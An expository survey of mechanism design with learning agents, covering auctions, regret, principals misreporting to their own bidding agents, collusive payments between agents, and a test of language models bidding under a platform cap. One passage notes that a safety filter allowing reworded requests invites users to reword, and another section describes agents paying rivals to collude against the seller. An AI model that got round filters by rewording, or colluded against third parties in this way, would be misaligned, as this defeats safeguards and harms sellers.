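# Mechanism Design for Autonomous Agents That Follow Learned Policies

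## Background: mechanisms, policies and agents that learn

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to choose the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants bring about the outcome the rule-maker, or *designer*, wants. The designer usually lacks the information needed to pick that outcome directly. A seller does not know what each buyer would pay, and a city does not know where each driver is going. The participants have this information but will misreport it when doing so benefits them. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's Nobel memorial prize in economics, the field dates from Leonid Hurwicz's work of 1960. Hurwicz introduced its central concept, incentive compatibility, in 1972.

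In the standard models, each participant makes a report or picks an action, but software now does much of the bidding, trading and routing. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, start from online advertising, where an advertiser types a few parameters into a website and the website's program enters a long sequence of auctions on the advertiser's behalf. The advertiser is the *principal* and the program is its *agent*. The agent follows a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation it may meet, and it may keep revising that policy as results come in. It isn't obvious which classical guarantees still hold with such agents, and stating the problem requires terms from both mechanism design and multi-agent learning.

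### A one-item auction

Suppose a painting is worth 10 dollars to Ana, 7 to Ben and 4 to Chloe. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, each submits one bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If everyone bids their value, Ana wins, pays 7 dollars and gains 3.

Each bidder's private value is their *type*, and the number they submit is their *report*. The *mechanism* is the rule that assigns an outcome to every possible set of reports, meaning who gets the painting and who pays what. Economists call this one a *direct mechanism* because each bidder reports only a type.

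Ana cannot do better than bidding her true value. Her bid determines whether she wins, but the other bids set the price. Any bid above 7 gives her the same gain of 3, and any bid below 7 gives her nothing. Ben could win by bidding 11, but he would pay 10 for something worth 7 to him. More generally, let $p$ be the highest rival bid and $v$ a bidder's value. Winning is worth $v-p$, and a bid of $v$ wins when $v-p$ is positive and loses when it is negative. Truthful bidding is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is optimal whatever the others do.

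A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when no participant gains by misreporting. In the dominant-strategy version, which Conitzer and Sandholm (2014), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, define alongside a weaker one, honesty must do at least as well as any lie, whatever the others report. Write $G_i(m_i,m_{-i};\theta_i)$ for what participant $i$ gains when their true type is $\theta_i$, they report $m_i$ and the others report $m_{-i}$. The condition is then

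$$G_i(\theta_i,m_{-i};\theta_i)\ge G_i(m_i,m_{-i};\theta_i)$$

for every participant, every true type and every possible set of reports. The auction is also *individually rational*, since a truthful bidder never pays more than their value and so never does worse than by staying at home.

The weaker version, Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, requires only that honesty be each agent's best choice on average, provided the others are honest. Even this can fail under rules that look fair. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives the example of a seller who values an object at 0 or 80 dollars and a buyer who values it at 20 or 100, with all combinations equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between them. A seller whose value is 0 expects 30 dollars from honesty, since the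 price is equally likely to be 10 or 50. By claiming 80, the seller can trade only with the high-value buyer, but at a price of 90, for an average of 45. Myerson's best symmetric fix makes honesty and lying equally profitable for this seller, at 33.33. Under it, however, one in six mutually beneficial trades fails when either the seller's value is 0 or the buyer's is 100, but not both.

### The revelation principle

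Mechanisms can have any number of rounds and use any kind of message, so there are infinitely many of them. The *revelation principle* narrows the search by showing that a direct mechanism in which everyone reports truthfully can produce any outcome that some mechanism produces in equilibrium.

A first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, illustrates the proof. If there are two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, each bids half their value in equilibrium. Now suppose a machine takes each bidder's reported value and bids half of it for them. If a bidder with a value of 8 could gain by reporting 6, they could also have gained in the original auction by bidding 3 instead of 4, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm describe this machine as an interface layer that acts strategically on each participant's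 behalf.

Myerson extends the argument to participants who also take actions that nobody else can see. A trusted mediator hears confidential reports and recommends an action to each person, so the plan needs *obedience* as well as honesty. The proof again uses the observation that nobody in equilibrium can gain by lying to themselves. The principle does not automatically cover learning agents, although the interface layer closely resembles a software agent. The layer starts with the equilibrium strategy built in, whereas a learning agent has to find its behaviour by playing, and what it finds depends on what its principal told it.

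The principle has other conditions, several of which matter for software. It guarantees that a truthful equilibrium exists, but not that participants will play it. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proved that the principle holds in every environment only if the designer judges each mechanism by her favourite equilibrium. In Whitmeyer's construction, two participants each want to be honest if the other is honest and to lie if the other lies, so honesty and lying are both equilibria of the direct mechanism. Adding a message that does not name any type can make lying unattractive and leave honesty as the only equilibrium, and no direct mechanism can match that. Payments largely remove this difficulty for designers who can charge or pay participants. With independent private types and payoffs that are additive in money, a direct mechanism with a single,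 truthful equilibrium can come arbitrarily close to the original mechanism's result.

The revelation principle also assumes unlimited computation. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) describes a game in which players must guess whether their types match and earn nothing if they send too many bits. Reporting a full type always exceeds the limit, so truthful direct reporting can never be an equilibrium. *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (2004) shows that asking for information over several steps can cut communication and computation from exponential to linear. A truthful direct mechanism may therefore exist but be too slow to run. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) identifies this limit as central for markets full of software agents.

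Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, points out that the argument for the revelation principle also needs each participant's equilibrium message to depend only on that participant's own type. Doval and Skreta note that, over several periods, the usual form of the principle relies on a designer who can commit to long-term contracts.

### Policies over many steps

Driving to work involves a sequence of decisions, unlike an auction bid, which is a single decision. In *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games*, Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) use a stylised road with two lanes. Drivers enter in groups, choose a lane, and get two later chances to switch. Each driver's private type is one of two destinations. The second lane is three times as slow as the first, but it can be quicker when the first is full.

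A driver is choosing between two lanes while everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. The *state* describes where she is and how congested the road is. Her *action* is to stay or switch. Each action brings a *reward*, here the delay with a minus sign, and leads to a next state with some probability. If those probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, and not on earlier history, this is a *Markov decision process*. Suppose each car, including hers, adds one minute of delay in the first lane and three in the second. With seven other cars in the first lane and one in the second, she is delayed eight minutes if she stays in the first and six if she moves to the second. Moving may still be a mistake if it leaves her behind a queue on the next stretch, so a good policy has to weigh later delays as well as the present one.

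*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for finding such a policy by trial and error. One common kind estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state. As the program drives, it uses the delays it encounters to correct these estimates, and it increasingly chooses the actions with the highest estimated reward.

Once all the drivers choose for themselves, the process becomes a *stochastic game*, in which everyone's joint action determines the rewards and the next state. Given everyone's policies and types, driver $i$ expects a total of

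$$U_i=\mathbb{E}\big[r_{i,0}+\gamma r_{i,1}+\gamma^2 r_{i,2}+\dots+\gamma^H r_{i,H}\big],$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the driver's reward at step $t$, which depends on the state, the joint action and the driver's own type. $H$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number below one that discounts later rewards. A *best response* is the policy that makes $U_i$ largest given what the others do. If the others' types and policies are fixed and depend only on the current state, finding one means solving a Markov decision process, which is why reinforcement learning keeps turning up as a tool for checking incentives.

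### Regret, and where learning leads

Learning theory often measures an agent against a modest standard. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, define the *regret* of participant $i$ after $T$ rounds as

$$R_i^T=\max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(u_i(b,b_{-i}^t)-u_i(b_i^t,b_{-i}^t)\Big),$$

where $b_i^t$ is what the participant did in round $t$, $b_{-i}^t$ is what the others did, and $b$ is one fixed action used throughout. If a driver averaged 30 minutes of delay over 100 mornings, and the best single lane would have averaged 27 in the same traffic, her regret is 300 minutes. A *no-regret learner* is an algorithm whose average regret per round goes to zero. The comparison keeps the others' past actions as they were, even though those drivers might have reacted had she driven differently.

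The standard example is *multiplicative weights*. The algorithm gives each action $a$ a weight $w_t(a)$, all equal at the start, and plays it with probability proportional to that weight. After each round it looks up what every action would have earned, $u_t(a)$, and updates

$$w_{t+1}(a)=w_t(a)\,e^{\eta u_t(a)},$$

where $\eta$ is a small learning rate. (A linear variant multiplies by $1+\eta u_t(a)$ instead.) With $\eta=0.1$ and two lanes, one earning 1 each round and the other 0, the algorithm picks the better lane 73% of the time after ten rounds and over 99% after fifty. With a suitable $\eta$ and bounded payoffs, total regret grows no faster than the square root of $T$, even against hostile opponents. Multiplicative weights is also a *mean-based learner*, one that rarely plays actions whose past total payoff is well behind the best.

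What a group of such learners ends up doing depends on which equilibrium concept their guarantees match. In a *Nash equilibrium* the participants choose independently, possibly at random, and each strategy is a best response to the rest. A *correlated equilibrium*, Robert Aumann's generalisation, allows a common signal such as a traffic light. A distribution $p$ over joint actions qualifies if nobody who hears their own part wants to do something else:

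$$\sum_{a_{-i}}p(a_i,a_{-i})\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\ge 0\quad\text{for all } i,a_i,a_i'.$$

A *coarse correlated equilibrium* asks for less. Each participant must decide before hearing anything, and the only alternative is to commit to one fixed action:

$$\sum_{a}p(a)\big[u_i(a)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\ge 0\quad\text{for all } i,a_i'.$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

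The last two can differ widely. Kolumbus and Nisan give a first-price auction in which both bidders value the item at 1 and always bid the same amount, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal probability. A coin flip settles ties, so each bidder earns about 0.271 on average. With bids in whole cents, the best fixed bid against this pattern is 0.47, which earns 0.265, so the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a bidder told to bid 0.46 can infer that the rival will too, and could bid 0.47 to earn 0.53 instead of an expected 0.27. The seller gets about 0.46 on average for an item both bidders value at 1.

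When every participant is a no-regret learner, the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This is almost true by definition, since the condition above is the no-regret property applied to every participant. Play need not settle on any one equilibrium in the set or come near a Nash equilibrium. *Internal* regret measures how much a participant would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it was played. If everyone uses algorithms that minimise internal regret, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. When each participant has only two actions, the two sets coincide. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if play between two mean-based no-regret learners converges, it reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium in which neither uses an action that is weakly dominated against what the opponent actually plays. That rules out the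 four-bid pattern, because a bid of 0.01 beats a bid of 0 when the rival bids 0 and does no worse otherwise.

Learners converge to a Nash equilibrium only in particular games, such as those where repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leaves one outcome, which is then also the only coarse correlated equilibrium. The guarantees are weaker still for reinforcement learning in a stochastic game. A learner can find a best response to fixed opponents under suitable conditions, but this guarantee no longer holds when the opponents are also learning, because their changing behavior changes the learner's environment.

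### Three changes when the participant is a policy

The principal now reports to an agent, which deals with the mechanism. Kolumbus and Nisan model this as a "meta-game". Each principal declares a type to its agent, the agents play for $T$ rounds as if the declarations were true, and each principal receives the average payoff computed from its true type. Standard incentive compatibility concerns what a bidder reports to the auction, so it does not settle whether a principal should report truthfully to its own agent. In a second-price auction between learning agents, a principal can sometimes gain by misreporting. Low regret does not rule this out, because it measures an agent's play against what the others actually did, which was partly a response to that agent.

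A deviation can also be a whole policy, which leaves far more deviations to check. Ana, bidding in whole cents up to 10 dollars, has 1,001 possible bids to compare. A driver's agent with two actions in each of 30 states has $2^{30}$ deterministic policies, over a billion. It can combine any of them with a false report, such as claiming the wrong destination and then driving however best exploits the routes the others received. A designer who checks false reports and disobedience separately will miss such a *double deviation*, and checking them together requires a search over policies.

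Finally, learning agents change their behaviour while the mechanism is running. Equilibrium analysis assumes settled strategies, but what a learner does in round 100 depends on the previous 99 rounds, including chance outcomes in the early ones. An incentive guarantee that holds for the policies agents eventually reach may fail for the policies they use before then. Others can also exploit this dependence on history, because anyone who can influence an agent's early payoffs can influence what it does later.

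### How this differs from dynamic mechanism design

Economists already have a theory of incentives over time, called dynamic mechanism design. It deals with a different problem, in which the designer stays involved throughout. *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2019) surveys this work, which includes auctions whose bidders' types change over time. In the model of *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021), a company manages a research group by setting its pay and headcount in response to annual progress reports. The group can lie in its reports, but the company takes the action. The company can also use the whole record of past reports, and the paper shows that mechanisms restricted to the current report and date can do arbitrarily worse. Continued contact can also support strong guarantees. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010)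 constructs payments, based on each participant's marginal contribution, that make both honesty and continued participation worthwhile after every possible history.

Guresti and colleagues study a designer who interacts with the participants only once, collecting their types and giving each a policy. The designer cannot ask for types again later or charge participants who deviate, such as a driver who changes lanes against advice, so each participant's incentive to follow its policy has to come from the policies given to the others. Kolumbus and Nisan study repeated auctions in which the rules and the bidders' values stay the same every round. Only the agents' bidding changes, and dynamic mechanism design normally treats how agents behave as settled by assuming that they already play optimally.

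## What a principal gains by misreporting to its own agent

An advertiser that delegates bidding to a learning agent must still choose what value to report to it. Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game between principals *manipulation-free* if it is a Nash equilibrium for every principal to declare its true type to its own agent.

A principal can gain by misreporting its value to its own agent because the report also affects what its rivals' agents learn. The false report makes its own agent maximise the wrong objective, so the principal gains only when the change in the rivals' behaviour helps it more than the change in its own agent's behaviour hurts it.

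### Second-price auctions between learning agents

Suppose two bidders with values of 1 and 0.5 use multiplicative-weights agents in a long series of second-price auctions. Bids lie on a grid, and no agent can bid above the value its principal declared. If both agents learned to bid truthfully, the first bidder would always win and pay 0.5. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, the first bidder wins almost every auction but pays only about 0.27 on average.

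The price is low because the losing agent stops learning too early. At the start, both agents bid roughly at random. For the low agent, a bid of 0.5 never does worse than any other bid, so the probability of that bid never falls below its starting level. The high agent therefore keeps facing bids of 0.5, which it can be sure of beating only by bidding more, and its probability of bidding 0.5 or less shrinks geometrically. Once the high agent always bids above 0.5, every bid available to the low agent loses and earns zero. Multiplicative weights then multiplies each of the low agent's weights by $e^0=1$, so its bidding probabilities stop changing. Its few early wins have shifted them slightly towards higher bids, but every bid from 0 to 0.5 permanently keeps a positive probability. The winner pays the low agent's bid, which averages only slightly more than the 0.25 that uniformly random bids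 would give.

Truthful bidding is still a Nash equilibrium of each auction, but so is any pair of bids in which the first bidder bids above 0.5 and the second bids below it. Nothing in the learning rule selects the truthful pair.

Suppose a principal values the item at 0.4 and its rival values it at 0.5. If both report honestly, the first principal's agent loses almost every auction and earns nothing. If the first principal declares 1 instead, the two agents bid as in the auction just described. Its agent wins nearly every time at about 0.27, for a gain of roughly 0.13 per auction, and the item goes to the bidder who values it less. An even higher declaration increases the gain because it gives the agent more bids above 0.5 to start from, so the agent makes fewer low bids early on and the rival's agent has fewer chances to learn.

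When the winner's declaration is very high, the winner pays about half of what the loser declares. A principal's best reply is therefore to exaggerate as much as possible, as long as its rival declares somewhat less than twice the principal's true value. The loser is indifferent between all the declarations that lose. Kolumbus and Nisan find a range of equilibria and no natural way to choose among them, so they can't predict the seller's revenue.

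The same behaviour appears with another standard algorithm, follow the perturbed leader, and in the generalised second-price auctions that search engines have used to sell several ad slots at once. This behaviour depends on the agents competing from the first round. If all of them first spend a long phase bidding uniformly at random, they learn to bid truthfully.

### First-price auctions

With the same kind of agents, a first-price auction gives principals a reason to be honest. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if play between two mean-based agents converges, the agent with the higher value wins almost every auction and pays roughly the lower value. As the background section explained, neither agent in such a limit uses a bid that is weakly dominated against what its opponent actually plays. Suppose the lower value is 0.5 and the high agent sometimes bids well below that. Compare the lowest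 bid that each agent still uses:

- If the two lowest bids are equal, raising one of them by a cent turns a tie into a win, so the original bid was dominated.
- If one is lower than the other, it always loses and earns nothing. It can survive only if no other bid would earn anything either, but a bid at or just under 0.5 would sometimes win at a profit.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the high agent's bids gather within a couple of grid steps of 0.5. To the principals, this looks exactly like a second-price auction with honest bidders, where the higher declaration wins and the lower one sets the price. Declaring the truth is then a dominant strategy, apart from losses that vanish over time.

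The theorem requires two mean-based agents, fixed values, no overbidding and play that converges. Convergence is the most doubtful of these conditions. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, found that convergence depends on how many bidders share the highest value. With three or more, mean-based agents converge to a Nash equilibrium. With two, they play an equilibrium in almost every round, although their bidding probabilities may never settle. When only one bidder has the highest value, which is the normal case when values differ, play may not converge in either sense.

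This doesn't refute the theorem, because the counterexample uses follow the leader, an algorithm that always plays the action with the best past average and does not guarantee low regret. Deng and colleagues also ran experiments in which the bidding probabilities of multiplicative-weights agents failed to settle, but the theorem assumes only that the long-run frequencies of bids settle. Those frequencies did settle in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation with values of 1 and 0.5, and they conjecture that the assumption is unnecessary for multiplicative weights. For bidders with different values, the case for honest reporting in first-price auctions therefore depends on an assumption that only simulations support so far.

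A principal can again gain by misreporting when the auction sells two items. In a generalised first-price auction for two ad slots, the higher bidder gets the top slot, the other gets the bottom slot, and each pays its own bid per click. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, the bottom slot gets half as many clicks as the top one and both bidders value a click at 1, so the slots are worth 1.5 in total. The auctioneer collects 33% of that in the Nash equilibrium. With learning agents and honest principals it collects 31%, as the two agents' bids rise together until one drops to zero and the cycle repeats.

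When the principals choose their declarations strategically, one declares the highest value it can and the other declares about 0.54. Their payoffs are then $5/6$ and $1/2$, together 89% of the total, and the auctioneer gets the remaining 11%. Each principal would prefer to be the one with the high declaration, but if both declare high values, both lose money. These figures come from a formula that closely matches the simulated bidding, though Kolumbus and Nisan have no proof that the agents must follow it.

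### Games other than auctions

Auctions might be a special case, so Kolumbus and Nisan study three other classes of game in a companion paper. In all three, a principal can usually gain by misreporting, but the outcome when all principals misreport varies a good deal.

One class is Cournot competition, where two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Let the price be 1 minus total output, and let each firm's cost be $1/2$ per unit. With honest declarations, each agent learns to produce $1/6$ and each firm earns $1/36$. If one firm declares a cost of $3/8$, its agent overproduces, and the rival's agent responds by cutting output from $1/6$ to $1/8$. The first firm's true profit rises to $1/32$. The rival has the same temptation, however. In equilibrium both declare $2/5$, both produce $1/5$, and profits fall to $1/50$, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.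 (Buyers do better, since the price drops from $2/3$ to $3/5$.)

Misreporting can also benefit both principals. Kolumbus and Nisan give a two-player game in which one principal has a dominant strategy that earns it 2. That principal would do better if it could publicly commit to its other strategy and let the opponent respond, but a no-regret agent given the true payoffs will not keep playing a dominated strategy. The principal can get its agent to do so by reporting false payoffs. In the resulting approximate equilibrium, the principals' payoffs approach 3 and 4, both higher than under truthful reporting. A principal can therefore gain by misreporting the game to its agent even when it has a dominant strategy in that game.

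The third class resembles matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In one example, a principal raises its payoff from $1/5$ to $1/3$ by lying while its opponent is honest. When both lie optimally, each gets exactly the payoff it would get if both were honest.

### Payments between agents

Principals can also gain by paying other agents. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) lets each principal fund payments from its own agent to other agents, depending on what everyone did in that round. Its first example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two no-regret agents learn to defect and earn $1/3$ each. If the first agent pays the second slightly more than $1/3$ whenever the second cooperates, cooperating becomes the second agent's dominant strategy, while the first goes on defecting. The first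 principal then nets almost $5/3$ and the second slightly more than $1/3$.

The same trick undermines the first-price auction. With values of 1 and 0.5 and no payments, the high bidder earns about 0.5 and the low bidder earns nothing. Let the high bidder's agent pay 0.25 whenever the low bidder's agent bids zero. In general, if the values are $v_1\ge v_2$ and the payment is $v_2/2$, the payoffs are

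$$v_1-v_2+\frac{v_2^2}{4v_1}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{v_2}{2},$$

which here come to 0.5625 and 0.25. All the bids now fall between 0 and 0.25, so the seller gets less than half of what it got before. The low bidder sometimes wins, but for any pair of values this wastes at most about 9% of the total. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that with two bidders, every equilibrium in payments leaves both of them better off and the seller worse off. So the first-price result protects a principal from having to lie to its agent, but it doesn't protect the seller from collusion.

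Second-price auctions do worse. For any number of bidders, if one has the single highest value, there is an approximate equilibrium in which the seller's revenue is zero. The top bidder's agent pays a tiny amount to every rival that bids zero. It is also committed to paying the rivals a very large sum if it ever bids anything other than its true value. Bidding its true value is therefore dominant for the top agent, so the rivals can't win at a profit, and their agents learn to bid zero and take the small payment. Once the agents have learned, the top agent never has to pay the large sum.

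The analysis assumes that principals know each other's values and keep their payment rules fixed long enough for the agents to adapt. Antitrust law restricts such payments between competing firms. But Kolumbus and colleagues point out that trading bots on blockchains already pay for priority in executing transactions, with little regulation.

### Within-range regret

All these results concern agents that learn while they play. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, looks instead at any agent that turns reports into actions by a fixed rule. Write $\pi_i(t)$ for the action the agent takes on report $t$, and $\text{Reach}_i$ for the set of actions that some report would produce. Let $U_i(m\mid\theta_i)$ be the expected payoff of action $m$ to a principal with true type $\theta_i$, when the other principals are honest and their agents' rules stay fixed. The agent's *within-range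 regret* is

$$W_i(\theta_i)=\max_{m\in\text{Reach}_i}U_i(m\mid\theta_i)-U_i(\pi_i(\theta_i)\mid\theta_i).$$

Dube proves that $W_i(\theta_i)$ equals the most the principal can gain by misreporting. As the report ranges over all possible types, the agent's action ranges over exactly the set $\text{Reach}_i$, so choosing the best report is the same problem as choosing the best reachable action. Honesty is therefore optimal if and only if no other report would lead the agent to an action the principal prefers.

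This is close to a restatement of the definitions, but it separates how well an agent performs from whether its principal has a reason to lie, which are easy to confuse. An agent that bids 10 cents whatever its principal reports may be useless, yet it gives the principal no reason to lie. Its regret against all possible bids could be large while its within-range regret is zero. Across 60,000 random games, Dube found that within-range regret was strictly smaller than ordinary regret in 58% of cases. Within-range regret averaged 1.17, compared with 1.64 for ordinary regret. Computing within-range regret exactly is intractable in general, but it can be estimated from samples, as the section on training and testing explains.

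Some agents simply bid whatever value their principal reports. In a second-price auction the true value is the best bid, so within-range regret is zero and honesty is optimal. In a first-price auction the principal earns nothing by reporting honestly, because the agent pays the full value whenever it wins. If the value is 200 and the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 300, a bid of $b$ earns $(200-b)\,b/300$ on average. This peaks at 33.3 when $b=100$, so the principal should report 100. These results are the reverse of those for multiplicative-weights agents, so whether a principal should be honest depends on how its agent bids as well as on the auction format.

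Dube presents Kolumbus and Nisan's results as instances of the same identity, but this seems too strong for the second-price case. The identity holds the rivals' behaviour fixed, and the gain in that case comes from changing it. When two principals value the item at 0.4 and 0.5 and both declare honestly, the higher-value principal's agent ends up bidding between 0.4 and 0.5. The other principal cannot profit from winning against those bids, so the within-range regret is essentially zero. Yet that principal gains about 0.13 per auction by declaring 1, because the rival's agent then learns to bid lower. The identity could be made to fit by treating the whole learning process as part of the mechanism, but computing the regret would then require simulating how every agent responds to every declaration.

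Many advertisers give their agent a budget, or a target for the average cost of a sale, instead of reporting a value. The agent then buys as much value as it can within that limit. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023) show in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* that an advertiser can gain by misreporting the limit in both first-price and second-price auctions.

In their second-price example, two advertisers compete for four ads. The first advertiser values them at 2.1, 40, 30 and 20, the second at 1, 20, 25 and 100, and their budgets are 20 and 49. Each agent bids a fixed multiple of its advertiser's values. With honest budgets, there is an equilibrium in which the first advertiser wins the first two ads, worth 42.1 to it. If it declares a budget of 10, it wins the first three, worth 72.1, in every equilibrium. Its agent then bids its full values, and the second advertiser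 cannot afford both the third and fourth ads, which would cost 50. Honest budgets also allow an equilibrium with this better allocation, so the first advertiser gains from the lie because it rules out the worse equilibrium.

Whether an auction makes honesty optimal therefore depends on which equilibria one compares. Alimohammadi and colleagues require honesty to be optimal in all of them. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) proposes two weaker tests. One compares the worst outcome under honesty with the worst under a lie, and the other compares the best outcomes. Second-price auctions pass both tests when advertisers report cost targets and their agents can scale bids differently for different ads. The budget example above would fail the worst-case test.

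| How the agent bids | What the principal reports | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Value | Lying can pay | Honesty is best if play converges |
| Bids the reported value | Value | Honesty is best | Lying pays |
| Buys the most value within a limit | Budget or cost target | Lying can pay | Lying can pay |
| As above, with one multiple for all bids | Budget or cost target | Lying can pay | Honesty is best |

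The last entry in the table has a drawback, because using one multiple for every bid is not optimal in a first-price auction. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that advertisers might respond by splitting a campaign into several with different limits. They also find that incentives to lie are weak when advertisers value the ads similarly and so compete intensely for all of them.

### Constraints on what an agent may do

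A platform may want to limit its agents, for instance by capping their bids. Dube considers constraints that alter the agent's chosen action and can only shrink the set of reachable ones. Let $a^*$ be the best reachable action for an honest principal before the constraint applies, and assume it is unique. Dube then defines three properties:

- The constraint is *binding* if an honest report no longer leads to $a^*$.
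- It is *truthful* if honesty is still the principal's best report.
- It is *capability-preserving* if some report still leads to $a^*$.

A binding constraint cannot both leave some report that leads to $a^*$ and keep honesty optimal. If it did, an honest report would have to earn as much as $a^*$ does. Since $a^*$ is the only action that earns that much, the honest report would lead to $a^*$, and the constraint wouldn't be binding. To quantify this tradeoff, let $\kappa$ be the fall in the best payoff the principal can reach, and let $W$ be the within-range regret under the constraint. If the constraint moves the honest action far enough from $a^*$ to lower the principal's payoff by at least $\delta$, then $\kappa+W\ge\delta$. The designer can choose how to split this loss between lower capability ($\kappa$) and a reason to lie ($W$), but cannot avoid it.

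In the earlier first-price auction, the principal's value is 200 and the rival bid is between 0 and 300. This time the agent is competent and bids half the reported value, which is optimal here. The platform leaves bids up to 40 alone and compresses any higher bid $b$ to $40+0.4(b-40)$. If the principal honestly reports 200, the agent bids 100, the platform compresses the bid to 64, and the principal earns $(200-64)\times 64/300\approx 29.0$ on average. If the principal instead reports 380, the agent bids 190, which is compressed to 100, and the principal earns the same 33.3 that an honest report would earn without compression. The principal therefore gains 4.3 by misreporting, and the compression does not prevent it from placing its optimal bid.

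With a hard cap at 40, every report of 80 or more leads to a bid of 40, so the principal gains nothing by exaggerating. It earns about 21.3 instead of 33.3, and the whole loss comes from reduced capability.

Dube ran this auction with 25 commercial language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI as the bidding agents. Dube told each model to maximise the client's expected surplus but didn't mention the soft cap, which Dube's code applied to the model's answer. For true values from 100 to 300, Dube tried 25 reports to find the most profitable one. Every model had positive within-range regret on average, ranging from 2.2 to 5.8, and the best report averaged between 1.2 and 1.8 times the true value. Under a second-price payment rule, where honesty would be optimal without the cap, the best report for five of the models was still about 1.5 times the true value.

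Seventeen of the 25 models bid exactly half the reported value up to a ceiling of 300, so their identical scores follow from the arithmetic of the cap and are less impressive than they sound. The test shows that current models can work out the best bid in a simple auction, and this ability creates the incentive to misreport. But the auction is stylised, Dube imposed the cap, and no principal misreported. The experiment did not measure the models' own safety training.

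Where the constraint applies also matters. A cap on the output distorts a choice the agent has already made. If the agent instead optimises subject to the constraint, it picks the best permitted action for the type its principal reports, so honesty remains optimal. The principal then loses only if the constraint rules out $a^*$.

To test this, Dube gave five of the models a menu of permitted bids, equal to a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the reported value. Four picked half, which cut their within-range regret from 5.79 to zero. GPT-4o usually picked three quarters, and its regret was 9.39, higher than under the output cap. The comparison is imperfect because the menu and the cap permit different sets of bids, but the best bid was available, exactly or almost exactly, in both. When Dube instead told the models the formula for the cap, only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 corrected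 for it accurately. The other three overshot and did worse than before. Applying a constraint during optimisation thus keeps principals honest only if the agent optimises competently.

Dube extends the argument to safety filters on language models. If a filter changes the answer to a plain request but allows the same answer when the request is reworded, users have a reason to reword. The theorem doesn't cover how hard it is to find the right wording, which may matter more in practice. It also measures capability by what the principal wants, so when a constraint is meant to stop the principal from getting something, a loss of capability is the intended result.

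The three-way conflict also concerns one agent at a time. Suppose two agents each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, they get 4 each, but an agent that hunts stag alone gets nothing. An agent that hunts hare always gets 3. Hare is the better choice against an opponent equally likely to do either, so a constraint that replaces stag with hare preserves each agent's best action by Dube's definition. But it also removes the equilibrium in which both hunt stag, which lowers the best total payoff from 8 to 6.

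### Randomised truthful auctions as a repair

A designer who wants honest reports in a second-price auction needs to keep the losing agent learning. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same problem affects deterministic truthful auctions in general. With multiplicative-weights agents, the runner-up learns to bid its value only if its learning rate is much faster than the winner's, and designers rarely control these rates. The runner-up has to finish learning while the winner is still making losing bids.

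Their solution is to add some randomness to the auction. In what they call the staircase auction, values lie between 0 and 1. The auctioneer picks one of two bidders by a coin flip and gives that bidder the item with probability equal to its bid $b$. The payment that makes this truthful is $b^2/4$ on average over the coin flip, so a bidder with value $v$ expects

$$\frac{vb}{2}-\frac{b^2}{4}.$$

The bidder's payoff is largest at $b=v$, and any other bid lowers it by $(v-b)^2/4$ whatever the rival does. For example, a bidder with value 0.5 that bids 0.25 loses about 0.016 per round compared with bidding its value, and its agent can learn from the difference. In a second-price auction, an agent with no chance of winning gets the same payoff from every bid, so it has no such difference to learn from.

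The auctioneer can run a second-price auction almost all the time and the staircase auction with a small probability, and truthful bidding is still strictly best. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that in this mixture, each mean-based agent converges to bidding the value its principal reported, regardless of what the other principals reported. A principal then can't influence what a rival's agent learns to bid in the long run, and the principal's gain from misreporting goes to zero.

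With this repair, the seller sometimes gives the item to the wrong bidder. More randomness makes the agents learn faster but wastes more rounds. If the seller uses a single fixed auction, the best compromise loses revenue on the order of $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, compared with a second-price auction with truthful bids. The loss falls to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ if the seller runs the staircase auction for an initial period and then switches to second-price at a time fixed in advance, regardless of the bids. For a million auctions, $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, though the actual losses also depend on logarithmic factors and on constants that vary with the bid grid. Without any repair, the loss grows in proportion to $T$ and is about 0.23 per auction in the example with values of 1 and 0.5.

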